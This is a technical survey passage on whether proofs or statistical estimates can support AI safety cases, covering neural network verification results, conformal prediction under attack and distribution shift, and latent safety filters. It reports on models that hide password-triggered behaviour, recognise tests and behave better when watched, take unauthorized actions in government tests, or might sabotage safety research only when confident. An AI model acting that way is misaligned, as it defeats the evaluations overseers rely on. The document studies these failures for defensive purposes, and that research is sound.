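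One reply is that the error of an estimate can itself be bounded statistically. The Alignment Research Center wants a method whose error, averaged over the randomness of training, is provably small. If the average squared error is at most ε², then at most 1% of networks can have an error above 10ε. So far, such a guarantee has been proved only for networks with random weights, and only up to an unspecified constant factor.

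A proof of the matching sampling principle would not be enough for very rare events. It would guarantee only the accuracy of sampling, and a Clopper-Pearson limit from the same number of clean runs would do about as well. Doing better depends on the hope that estimators will be more accurate on trained networks than the principle guarantees.

The estimator also depends on the explanation being accurate. The centre argues that the estimator needn't be able to check this, because the guarantee would come from the process that produced the explanation. Checking would multiply the computing time by about the number of weights, which is in the billions for a large model. A safety case would then have to include the explanation's accuracy as a side claim with its own evidence.

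The centre also replies that proofs are a worse option, since a proof about a large network may guarantee nothing. That is a good reason to use estimates for deciding what to test or how to train. Jones and colleagues, for example, used forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks. They picked the better one 63% of the time, and 79% when the two differed by more than a factor of 100. But a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the lack of a useful proof doesn't make an estimate reliable.

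### Structure that somebody has hidden

The presumption of independence is most dangerous when somebody has deliberately hidden a pattern. Most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from its code in a feasible time beyond what it outputs for each input. The Alignment Research Center accepts that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analyzing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. An estimator that assumed there was no hidden trigger would give a low risk estimate even if there were one.

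The centre's answer is to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the initial random numbers are enough to reproduce every weight, however complicated the finished network looks.

This helps only someone who has a trustworthy record of the training. A company that builds a product on another developer's model usually has no such record, and neither does an outside inspector who receives only the weights. Forecasts from samples can't replace the record. If a secret password triggers the behaviour, none of the test queries contains it, and the ten highest scores can't be used to predict what the model would do when given the password.

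A sound proof method would not find the trigger either. But it could not prove the network is safe, so the developer would at least know there was no guarantee.

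## Do bounds stay tight enough to be useful as systems grow?

The Alignment Research Center expects proofs about networks to guarantee less and less as the networks grow. This is the first point on which the positions part. Researchers who compute enclosures are still trying to make them scale. Those who bound failure rates or verify interfaces can largely avoid the problem, because the size of the network hardly enters into their calculations, but their difficulty grows with something else:

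| Kind of bound | What makes it harder | What hardly matters | What happens when it gets too hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure of a network's outputs | More neurons, more inputs, wider input ranges | How rare the failures are | The bound is loose, or time runs out |
| Limit on a failure rate from samples | Rarer failures | Size of the network | The limit stays far above the target, or the system has to withhold many answers |
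| Verified interface | More types of action, more powerful actions, more routes to the outside world | Size of the model behind it | The interface forbids useful work, or the proof covers very little |
| Worst case over a set of models | More things in the environment that could matter | Size of the AI | Some model predicts harm from almost every action |

The last row can become a problem even in small systems. The exploding bandit had only ten arms, but the guarantee required cut-offs that blocked nearly everything. For the first two rows, there are measurements at several sizes.

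### Three points on a line

Mirman and colleagues proved in 2021 that for some very simple tasks, the slack in interval arithmetic will sometimes matter whichever network a designer chooses.

Their example has three points, −2, 0 and 2. The network's output should be positive at 0 and negative at the other two. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the most anyone could require is that the output keeps the correct sign for every input less than 1 away from each point.

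The function f(x) = 1 − |x| does this perfectly, and a small network can compute it as

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Now let x be anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6. The true range of f is [0.4, 1], so the output is always positive. Interval arithmetic gives each ReLU a range of [0, 0.6] and the whole function a range of [−0.2, 1], because it allows both ReLUs to equal 0.6 at once. That range includes negative values, so it can't be used to prove that the output is positive. For this network, the method fails once x can be 0.5 or more away from zero in both directions.

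A different network might do better, but no network's computed enclosures can confirm the correct sign on every range between −1 and 1. The output has to change sign at −1 and at 1, and a network's output has no jumps, so it must be 0 at both places. Mirman and colleagues go through the operations that make up a network and show that if a network has the same output at two inputs, the computed enclosure for some range strictly between them includes that output. So for some range strictly between −1 and 1, the enclosure includes 0, although the true output there is always positive.

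This theorem only rules out a proof that covers every distance below 1. A proof that covers every distance up to 0.99 would be just as good in practice, and earlier results that Mirman and colleagues cite suggest that one is possible. A well-known theorem states that networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The earlier work proved a version for networks that intervals can analyse, where two hidden layers are enough.

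The limit is much more severe for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the points continue along the line, 2 apart, with alternating signs. Once there are 25 points, intervals can't prove for any such network that the answer stays right within even 0.1 of each point. For a distance α, the number of points is 2/α, rounded up, plus 5. Networks with one hidden layer that are robust to the full distance exist for any number of points, so the weakness is in the method of proof.

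The theorem also doesn't apply to programs that split the input range. In the example, one split at zero is enough. For x between 0 and 0.6, ReLU(−x) is always 0, so the computed range of [0.4, 1] is exact. Splitting tightens the bounds but takes more computing time. Verifying a network completely is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Experiments are needed to show whether the networks people want to use are near that worst case.

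### Certified accuracy, then and now

A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change to the image would alter the answer. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues reported that the best certified accuracy on it was 60.5%, while the best ordinary accuracy was above 95%.

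In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give recent figures for networks trained to be easy to verify. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image. TinyImageNet has somewhat larger photographs of 200 kinds of object.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images on which time ran out |
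|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels out of 255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Progress has been slow. For changes of 8 levels, Gowal and colleagues' 2018 result amounts to a certified accuracy of 32.0%, so eight years of work have added about 3.5 percentage points. Training networks to have these guarantees also lowers their ordinary accuracy. A network that classifies 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly is too inaccurate for anyone who doesn't need a proof.

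The first two rows are the most direct evidence on growth. Widening the network made it slightly more accurate but lowered its certified accuracy by almost six points, and the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit more than twice as often. The wide network may be no less robust. If every image that timed out is safe, its certified accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network.

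The other rows are less discouraging. For changes of 8 levels, widening made almost no difference, and on TinyImageNet the certified accuracy rose slightly. But the verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, which used more than 800 hours of computing without an answer. Ladner and colleagues consider this a major bottleneck for further progress.

### What wins the verification competition

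VNN-COMP has compared verification programs every year since 2020. For each problem, the program is given a network and has to prove a property of it or find a counterexample within a time limit. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry, which tries an attack and then computes bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

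The 94% comes from an unrepresentative sample of the problems people might want to verify. A set of problems gets into the main track only if at least half the competing teams vote for it, and teams have little reason to vote for problems their programs can't handle.

The results for individual sets of problems are more informative than the total. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that at least one program solved every problem in at least eleven of that year's 16 main sets. Here are five of the sets, with the share that α,β-CROWN solved:

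| Set of problems | Weights in the network | Inputs that can vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Generated pictures of a car ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 100% |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 100% |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |

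The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The program solved all the problems for networks with five inputs and up to 68 million weights, but only about two thirds of the problems for CIFAR-100 networks, which have 3,072 inputs and a small fraction as many weights. A program can divide the range of five inputs into small pieces, but it can't do that with 3,072.

The width of the ranges also matters. The moving camera changes thousands of pixels, but each changes very little because the camera moves by only a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. The CIFAR-100 set is also harder than a random sample of photographs, because its designers removed the images that a quick check could verify.

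The largest network in either competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and about 150,000 inputs. In some of its problems only one pixel can change, and in others all of them can.

Verification programs can also give wrong answers. On the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, a program called NNV reported 190 proofs, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 problems had both a reported proof and a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues counted 19 wrong answers from NNV after allowing for small rounding errors in the counterexamples. One of NNV's modes uses conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and this could explain the conflict.

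In 2026, the program in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. So a safety case that cites a proof from such a program also needs evidence that the program works correctly. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every program to output its proofs, so that another program can check them.

### Transformers and text

Language models are transformers, whose attention mechanism multiplies values that both depend on the input. These products are harder to bound than the weighted sums and ReLUs of a basic network. The competition's robustness problems for transformers use two image classifiers, which their designers kept to two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 weights because transformers are so hard to verify. A verifier must prove that changing pixels by one brightness level cannot alter the answer. The networks classify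 only about 60% of unchanged images correctly.

One set of problems uses networks that generate pictures of a car ahead. They all have at least 500,000 weights, and some are larger transformers. The property to be checked is that a second network, given the generated picture, estimates the car's distance to within a small margin. Three programs solved every problem in the set in 2025, but these networks have only five inputs.

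Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 100,000 times as many weights as the transformers in the robustness problems. It also isn't obvious what range of inputs a proof about text should cover, because a word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel can.

The competition has only one set of problems about language, and it avoids both difficulties. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a tiny network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. One task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers generate rewordings of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists, and ask whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

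In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these problems, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for the other 647. A counterexample may be a point in the box that no real sentence produces. A proof covers only rewordings whose numbers fall inside the box, and none of the language model's own behaviour.

### The least a model must leave unanswered

A larger model can be easier to bound statistically than a small one. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (June 2026) considers a system that can decline to answer and must keep the error rate of the answers it gives at or below a target.

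Suppose a model gets 24 of 100 questions wrong, and the target is an error rate of at most 10% among the answers it gives. The best possible system would withhold only wrong answers. Withholding 15 would leave 9 errors in 85 answers, or 10.6%, so it would have to withhold 16, leaving 8 errors in 84 answers, or 9.5%. For a large number of questions with the same initial error rate, the minimum share it would have to withhold is 15.6%.

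In general, let μ be the model's error rate, α the target and p the share of questions the system answers. The answers it gives contribute at most αp to the overall error rate, and the ones it withholds contribute at most 1 − p, even if they are all wrong. Therefore μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

No amount of calibration data or clever statistics can get below this floor. The study calculated it for four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, with a target of 10%:

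| Task | 3 billion weights | 7 billion | 14 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in news articles | 35.6% | 25.6% | 17.8% | 15.6% |
| Trivia questions | 50.0% | 38.9% | 26.7% | 18.9% |
| Questions typed into a search engine | 82.2% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Science exam questions | 47.8% | 41.1% | 31.1% | 20.0% |
| Humanities exam questions | 27.8% | 21.1% | 13.3% | 7.8% |
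| Extracting data into a fixed format | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |

The floor depends on the error rate but not on the size of the model, so it falls as models improve. These are fairly small open models, so stronger ones should have lower floors.

But to reach the floor, the system would have to identify which of its answers are wrong. The models' average confidence ranged from 74% to 97% across tasks, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. The study tested 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and target, with targets from 5% to 20%. The most successful method certified 80 of them, or 11%. At a target of 10%, it certified very little apart from the data extraction. Combining several confidence scores improved the ranking of answers slightly but didn't certify anything new.

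A stricter error target doesn't much raise the floor on the share of answers withheld. For the largest model's work on names, tightening the target from 10% to 0.1% raises the floor from 15.6% to 23.9%, since even a target of zero only requires withholding the 24% of answers that are wrong. Showing that the target has been met is harder. Even a better model needs the same 3,000 error-free answers to show an error rate below 0.1%, and the confidence score has to flag almost every mistake. If each trial is a day's work by an agent instead of a short answer, 3,000 error-free trials take 3,000 agent-days. So as models become more reliable and take on longer tasks, proving their reliability can still take more work.

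### How many safe actions a filter blocks

A safety filter can stay within its limit on missed dangers by refusing almost every action. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, from November 2026, counts how many safe actions such filters refuse. In the experiment, a planner steers a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze with one block in it. The ball's position and speed are known, but the block appears only in the camera images. The filter checks each action before the ball moves, and the ball brakes if the filter refuses. An action is dangerous if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

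The study compares three designs. The first puts a classifier on top of a finished world model. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's own training. The third leaves the world model alone and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels only. Conformal calibration then sets each filter's threshold for the same permitted miss rate. These are the shares of safe actions that the filters refused:

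| Permitted miss rate | Classifier on the world model | Labels in the world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 64% | 28% |
| 2% | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

At a miss rate of 2%, the planner reached 39% of the reachable goals with the first filter, 32% with the second and 72% with the third. With no filter, it also reached 72%, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision, compared with about 7% with the third filter.

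The refusals occur partly because the encoder discards information. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter distinguished none of the pairs, although the block was visible in its images. The second distinguished 10% and the third 86%.

They also proved a minimum for how many safe actions a coarse filter must refuse. Such a filter groups similar situations and actions into cells and makes one decision per cell. To let through no dangerous action in the data, it has to refuse every cell that contains one, including all the safe actions there. Those cells held 96% to 97% of the safe actions for the first design and 44% to 46% for the third. The trained filters refused far fewer safe actions because they can make distinctions within a cell and may miss a few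 dangerous actions.

The first filter again shows the weakness of marginal coverage. It missed 15% of the dangers caused by the block, but still met its 2% limit on average because it missed a much smaller share of those caused by the walls, which are more common.

The experiment has one maze, one block and one world model, so it can't show how refusals grow with the number of things a filter has to detect. Even here, though, the best filter had to refuse more than a quarter of the safe actions to reach a miss rate of 0.2%, which is still far too high for most safety cases.

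### Systems that are easy to bound

Defenders of bounding can reply that most of these systems were not designed to be bounded. Engineers could design networks so that bounds can be calculated, just as they design bridges so that loads can be calculated.

There is good evidence that the same behaviour can be easy or hard to verify, depending on how a network produces it. Ladner and colleagues describe a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. For instance, x is always equal to

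1 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x)

but this version has two ReLUs that bend at x = 1. If the input range includes 1, a verifier has to approximate both bends or cut the range there. If a rewrite can make a network harder to verify without changing what it does, then some networks must have an equivalent that is easier. Nobody has shown how to find one for a large trained model.

Training for verifiability also works to some extent, but it reduces accuracy on the photographs. The best certified network for the smaller changes loses more than ten points of ordinary accuracy, and the networks for the larger changes lose almost forty. A company that sells a general-purpose model is unlikely to accept such losses unless a regulator or a customer requires a proof.

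In the maze, adding safety labels to the training of the whole world model achieved almost nothing, while a separate encoder, which describes each situation with 20 numbers instead of 192, halved the refusals at the 2% limit. The verified payment software likewise doesn't require anyone to make the language model itself easy to analyse. The best form of the reply is probably that a developer can leave the large model alone and put a small, checkable part between it and the harm. But that part has to detect the harm to prevent it. Enforcing a payment limit requires only the amount, whereas a filter against harmful advice has to interpret the advice, and may have to grow along with the model it checks.

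Better tools will help too. Two researchers directed an AI coding agent for two months, and it wrote most of the program that came second in 2026, with 3,108 problems solved. If AI can build such a good verifier that quickly, progress may be faster in the next few years than in the last eight. But faster programs don't change how the number of pieces grows with the number of inputs, so a better way of computing the bounds would matter more than a faster version of the current one.

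Researchers could largely settle the dispute by training a series of networks, each ten times as large as the last, using whatever training makes verification easiest. They would try to prove the same property, one that matters for safety, for every network, and let verification time grow only in proportion to network size. If the share of cases proved held steady while ordinary accuracy kept up with that of normally trained networks, the Alignment Research Center's pessimism would be wrong for that property. If the share kept falling even with the best training available, enclosures would be useful only for small components.

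The 2026 results include a very short series of this kind, with only two network sizes, standard and wide, and mixed results. The compact-proofs experiment varied the length of the proof but not the size of the network. Ladner and colleagues propose including problems designed to track progress from year to year, which would at least show whether the programs are catching up. A theorem could show that bounds do not stay tight enough, but it would have to cover every efficient proof method and the kinds of network that training actually produces. The theorem about three points covers only intervals.

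## Do the assumptions hold outside the test?

A tight bound can still be wrong, because its proof holds only under the assumed conditions. Predictions depend on assumptions too. The second dispute is over which kind of argument fails more often once a system is used outside the test, and whether anyone notices the failure.

Conformal prediction provides the best evidence because anyone with labelled cases can check its numerical guarantee. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which three studies from the second half of 2026 broke in different ways, all without retraining the model.

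### The same questions, in company

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open language models to produce sets of answers that would contain the right answer 90% of the time, using multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then asked the same questions after a made-up conversation in which other models had all picked the same wrong answer. Coverage, the share of sets that contained the right answer, fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. When the other models instead disagreed with each other or all gave the right answer, coverage rose slightly.

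In one illustration, the prediction set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.42. When a model answers alone, it assigns the right answer a probability of 0.55, so the set includes it. When the model answers alongside others, the right answer's probability drops to 0.25 and the wrong answer's rises to 0.70, so the set contains only the wrong answer.

Coverage can fall much further on some questions than it does on average. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and looked at the questions where the right answer had barely made it into the set. Pressure cut coverage on these from 87% to 47%. An attacker doesn't need to know the right answers to find vulnerable questions. Putting pressure on only the tenth of questions with the lowest reported confidence cut coverage there from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%.

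Some models resisted better than others. With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma-9B stayed at 90% and Qwen-7B fell to 61%. A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion weights, fell to 63%, even though it was the most confident model when answering alone.

Hu and Su also tested a rule under which the system acts alone if the set contains one answer and asks a person otherwise. On 71% of the questions where pressure had turned the larger Qwen model's answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer. The system would have acted on that answer without asking anyone, and to an operator it would have looked certain.

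### A different setting of the same model

Companies often store a model's weights less precisely to save memory. They also change the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely answers. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models in twelve configurations, combining three levels of precision with four temperatures.

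Suppose a model gives three one-word answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A threshold of 0.25 keeps the first two answers at the old temperature but only the first at the new one. If the second answer is right, the set no longer contains it.

Doula and Mühlhäuser ran the models at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a target coverage of 90%. On MMLU-Pro, a hard set of exam questions, coverage averaged 90.2% when they had calibrated in the same configuration, 63.9% across the other eleven calibration configurations, and 50.8% with the worst of these for each model.

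The sets also got smaller, averaging about 7.1 answers with matching calibration and 4.0 without it, on questions with up to ten options. An operator who watched only their size would have thought the system had become more certain.

The damage varied a lot. On a dataset of simple phone commands, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, and in some other cases the sets covered more than the target required.

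A prediction can hold up better than the bound under this change. In the example, the model's top answer stays the same at any temperature, so an estimate of how often that answer is right would still hold. But the developer can easily find the cause by comparing the two configurations, and can refuse to use a threshold from the wrong one. This works only if the developer knows the configuration, and a company using an outside supplier's model may not know it.

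### From photographs to sketches

In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) studied three models that match pictures to written labels. They calibrated the models on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and tested them on sketches of the same kinds of object. Average coverage fell only from 90% to about 86%.

Coverage was far lower for some kinds of object, falling below 70% for 10% to 12% of all kinds. With 50 sketches of each kind, chance alone would put almost none that low. For the worst kinds, the sets never contained the right label.

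A model's performance on a kind of object in photographs barely correlated with its coverage of that kind in sketches. Using larger models didn't eliminate the low coverage. Even the most accurate one had coverage below 70% on 11% of the kinds.

A stricter coverage target helped very little. At 99.9%, one model's prediction sets grew to 453 of the 1,000 labels, but coverage for the worst kind of object was still only 31%.

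### What the repairs cost

The standard fix when the mix of cases changes is to reweight the calibration data. Suppose 80% of the calibration questions are about history and 20% about law, but users ask about each equally often. Each history question then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each law question gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The threshold is the score with 90% of the total weight at or below it.

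The new question also has a weight, and the method has to treat its score as the worst possible. If there are 99 calibration questions, each with a weight of 1, and the new question has a weight of 20, it makes up 20/119 of the total, or 17%. That exceeds the permitted 10%, so the method has to return every possible answer, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, avoid this by replacing the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. They estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old questions from new ones, which requires new questions but not their answers. They calibrated 16 models on one subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Median coverage rose for every model, and the sets grew modestly. However, the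 guarantee falls short of 90% by an amount that depends on how differently the model scores old and new questions, which nobody can measure without the answers to the new ones.

Another repair is to use the strictest threshold that any plausible condition would require. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated in all twelve configurations and used the threshold that kept the most answers. On MMLU-Pro, this restored average coverage to about 92% and increased the average set size from 4.0 to 7.5 answers. Sets averaged 7.1 answers with matching calibration, so most of the increase corrected overconfidence.

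Setting the threshold for the worst case can be much more wasteful when conditions differ more. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, tested 100 mixes of 26 groups of images. The threshold for the hardest group kept coverage above the target in every mix, but severely overshot it. Reweighting by the estimated mix kept coverage much closer to the target.

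Reweighting does nothing against the pressure in Hu and Su's experiment, because the questions are the same as before and every weight is therefore 1. Treating the conversation as part of the question doesn't help either, because an attacker can keep changing it. Recalibrating on answers given under pressure does restore 90%, but the developer has to know which questions the system will answer under pressure. Under the rule about asking a person, the system would then act alone on 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6%.

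These are the main repairs for which the studies give set sizes:

| Repair | What the developer needs | Coverage before and after | Average set before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest threshold over twelve configurations (Doula and Mühlhäuser) | Labelled answers in every configuration | 64% to 92% | 4.0 to 7.5 of up to 10 |
| Recalibration under pressure (Hu and Su) | Knowledge of which questions face pressure | 76% to 90% | 2.4 to 3.1 of 4 |
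| A threshold for each kind of object, from photographs (Sharma and Dutta) | Labelled photographs | Worst kind: 0% to 0% | 27 to 45 of 1,000 |
| A threshold for each kind of object, from sketches (Sharma and Dutta) | Labelled sketches of every kind | Worst kind: 0% to 75% | 27 to 39 of 1,000 |

The last repair works best for rare failures, but it requires labelled examples from the new conditions. With only 15 labelled sketches of each kind (15,000 in all), coverage for the worst kind reached about 53%.

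### Tests that the model recognises

Exchangeability also fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because its failures are then concentrated among the real uses.

Suppose a model recognises 99 tests in 100 and behaves perfectly in those, but fails in 1% of the cases it takes to be real. Its failure rate in testing is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. It has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure, and that result would put the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at 0.1%. In real use it fails 1% of the time, which is ten times that limit.

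In general, let u be the share of tests that the model takes for real use. If it behaves in those tests as it would in real use, then

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests / u

If the model fails to recognise only 1% of tests (u = 1%), a limit of 0.1% from testing becomes a limit of 10% in use. If it recognises every test, u is zero and no number of tests gives any limit. Reweighting can't help then, because there are no unrecognised tests to give more weight to.

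Nobody can measure u directly. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave no differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run into this problem. During its tests in July 2026, some models took actions it had not authorized. A review of 122 runs across seven models found 19 such actions, as Lagonsin reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026). AISI replayed the most serious case and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models misbehaved less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

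So the lower rate could mean that the newer models are safer, better at recognising tests, or both. If u fell by half between two models, the measured failure rate could also fall by half even if the models behaved the same in real use. The replay also gives a reason not to rely too much on what models say, because telling the original model that the person affected was real did not make it behave better.

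A test that finds no sabotage is hard to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. But UK AISI points out that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the current method might not catch this. Such a model could pass even if it believed every test was real.

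Predictions based on test results have the same weakness, but a proof about a payment limit does not, because it holds whatever the model infers about its situation.

### World models that are confidently wrong

A learned world model can fail even without an adversary. A safety filter that relies on its predictions, like the one from Nakamura and colleagues, may then step in too late or not at all.

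*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* proposes a remedy. Several extra models predict the next state, and if they disagree too much, the filter treats that state as a failure to avoid. Conformal prediction sets the limit on disagreement. In a simulated test with 1,000 starting positions, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one:

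| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter with calibrated disagreement | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| Filter that also counts ordinary randomness as uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

Calibrated disagreement prevented a third of the failures that the ordinary filter allowed, but its failure rate of one in five is still very high.

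The conformal guarantee here also limits only how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations, which is the less important kind of error. It doesn't limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar danger, because the calibration data contain only familiar situations. In a test with a simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states with the calibrated limit on disagreement, but only 43% when the researchers raised that limit by 0.3.

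Disagreement is also a poor warning if all the models make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery patch to a simulated track, on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. None of the extra models had been trained on such a patch, so their predictions were similar and all wrong. Their disagreement stayed below the limit until the car crashed. A second filter, which compared its safety estimates with each other, also failed to detect the problem, because the estimates all came from the same wrong model.

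### Adjusting while the system runs

Cao and Bansal compare each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. Their filter draws a region around the next predicted state, with a radius based on recent errors, and evaluates an action by the worst state in that region. On the slippery patch, the errors jumped, so the region grew and the filter steered away in time.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the permitted error rate as it goes. With the paper's settings, the permitted rate drops by 4 percentage points each time the true state falls outside the region, which widens the region, and rises by 1 point each time the state falls inside. These changes cancel out when the state falls outside one time in five, which is the target miss rate of 20%.

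This works without exchangeability. The permitted rate can't drift far, because once it reaches zero the region contains every state and the next step can't be a miss. Five misses in a row are enough to bring it from 20% to zero. The miss rate after T steps is therefore always within 17/T of the target, which is 17 percentage points after 100 steps (about seven seconds on the real robot) and 1.7 points after 1,000 steps.

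A region that contains every state would stop the robot from doing anything, so Cao and Bansal cap the radius. They calibrate the cap on earlier runs, which again requires assuming exchangeability. For a simulated run of 100 steps, this guarantees with 95% probability that at most 47% of the true states fall outside the region. The guarantee covers errors in the model's compressed picture of the world, not accidents. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee.

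The filter still helps in practice. In one experiment, a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin while the filter received camera images about two thirds of a second late. The filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the three alternatives. In simulated tests, however, it left more tasks unfinished when the world model was wrong.

### Threats outside the assumed set

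Enclosures don't rely on exchangeability, but they cover only the inputs and disturbances included in the analysis. In the cruise-control proof, the leading car travels at about 32 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it covers about 135 metres in five seconds. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared instead, it stops after 64 metres. At the five-second mark it is then about 71 metres behind its position in the proof, and the smallest starting gap was only 79 metres. The following car may still stop in time, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

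A wider range of braking would cover this case, but other threats, such as a ladder falling off the leading car, don't fit any range in the model. Similarly, a proof that a network withstands small changes to every pixel doesn't cover a sketch, in which most pixels change a lot. The filters based on disagreement have the same gap, since their design assumes there are no unknown disturbances.

A monitor can check the assumed limits while the system runs. If braking is assumed to be at most 2 and a sensor measures 3, the proof no longer applies and a backup can take over. But the monitor can only check quantities that somebody thought to measure, and the alarm has to come early enough for the backup to work.

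### Which broken assumptions a check can detect

The assumptions behind these arguments differ greatly in how easily anyone can check them while the system is running:

| Assumption | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The configuration is the calibrated one | Compare the settings | Changes that a supplier doesn't disclose |
| Disturbances stay in the assumed range | Measure them | Disturbances without a sensor |
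| New cases resemble the calibration cases | Compare the inputs | A change in how the model answers the same input |
| The world model is accurate | Compare predictions with observations | An error that first appears as an accident |
| The model behaves in use as it did in tests | Review a random sample of real uses | Rare failures, and harm done before the review |
| Every effect passes through the interface | Look for effects missing from the log | Effects that nobody looks for |
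| The true theory had enough prior weight | None | Everything |

Reviewing real uses is the most general check because it doesn't depend on knowing what went wrong. It also takes few labeled cases to detect a large drop in coverage. Suppose a reviewer labels 50 random cases and raises an alarm if the sets miss the right answer in ten or more. If coverage is still 90%, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%. If coverage has fallen to 74%, as in Hu and Su's experiment, the chance of an alarm is 87%.

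If pressure on a chosen tenth of the questions lowers the figure to 86%, the reviewer needs about 600 cases to detect the fall with similar reliability. To check a failure rate of one in a million, the reviewer needs millions of cases, as the original tester did. So this check works for frequent, tolerable errors but is of little use for catastrophes.

None of these studies measures how often assumptions fail in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately created the conditions that broke them. They do show that neither kind of argument is always more fragile, and that both can fail without any visible sign. A change of temperature can invalidate a conformal bound without invalidating an accuracy estimate, while social pressure invalidates both. The bound's advantage is that its assumptions are usually specific enough for someone to build a check.

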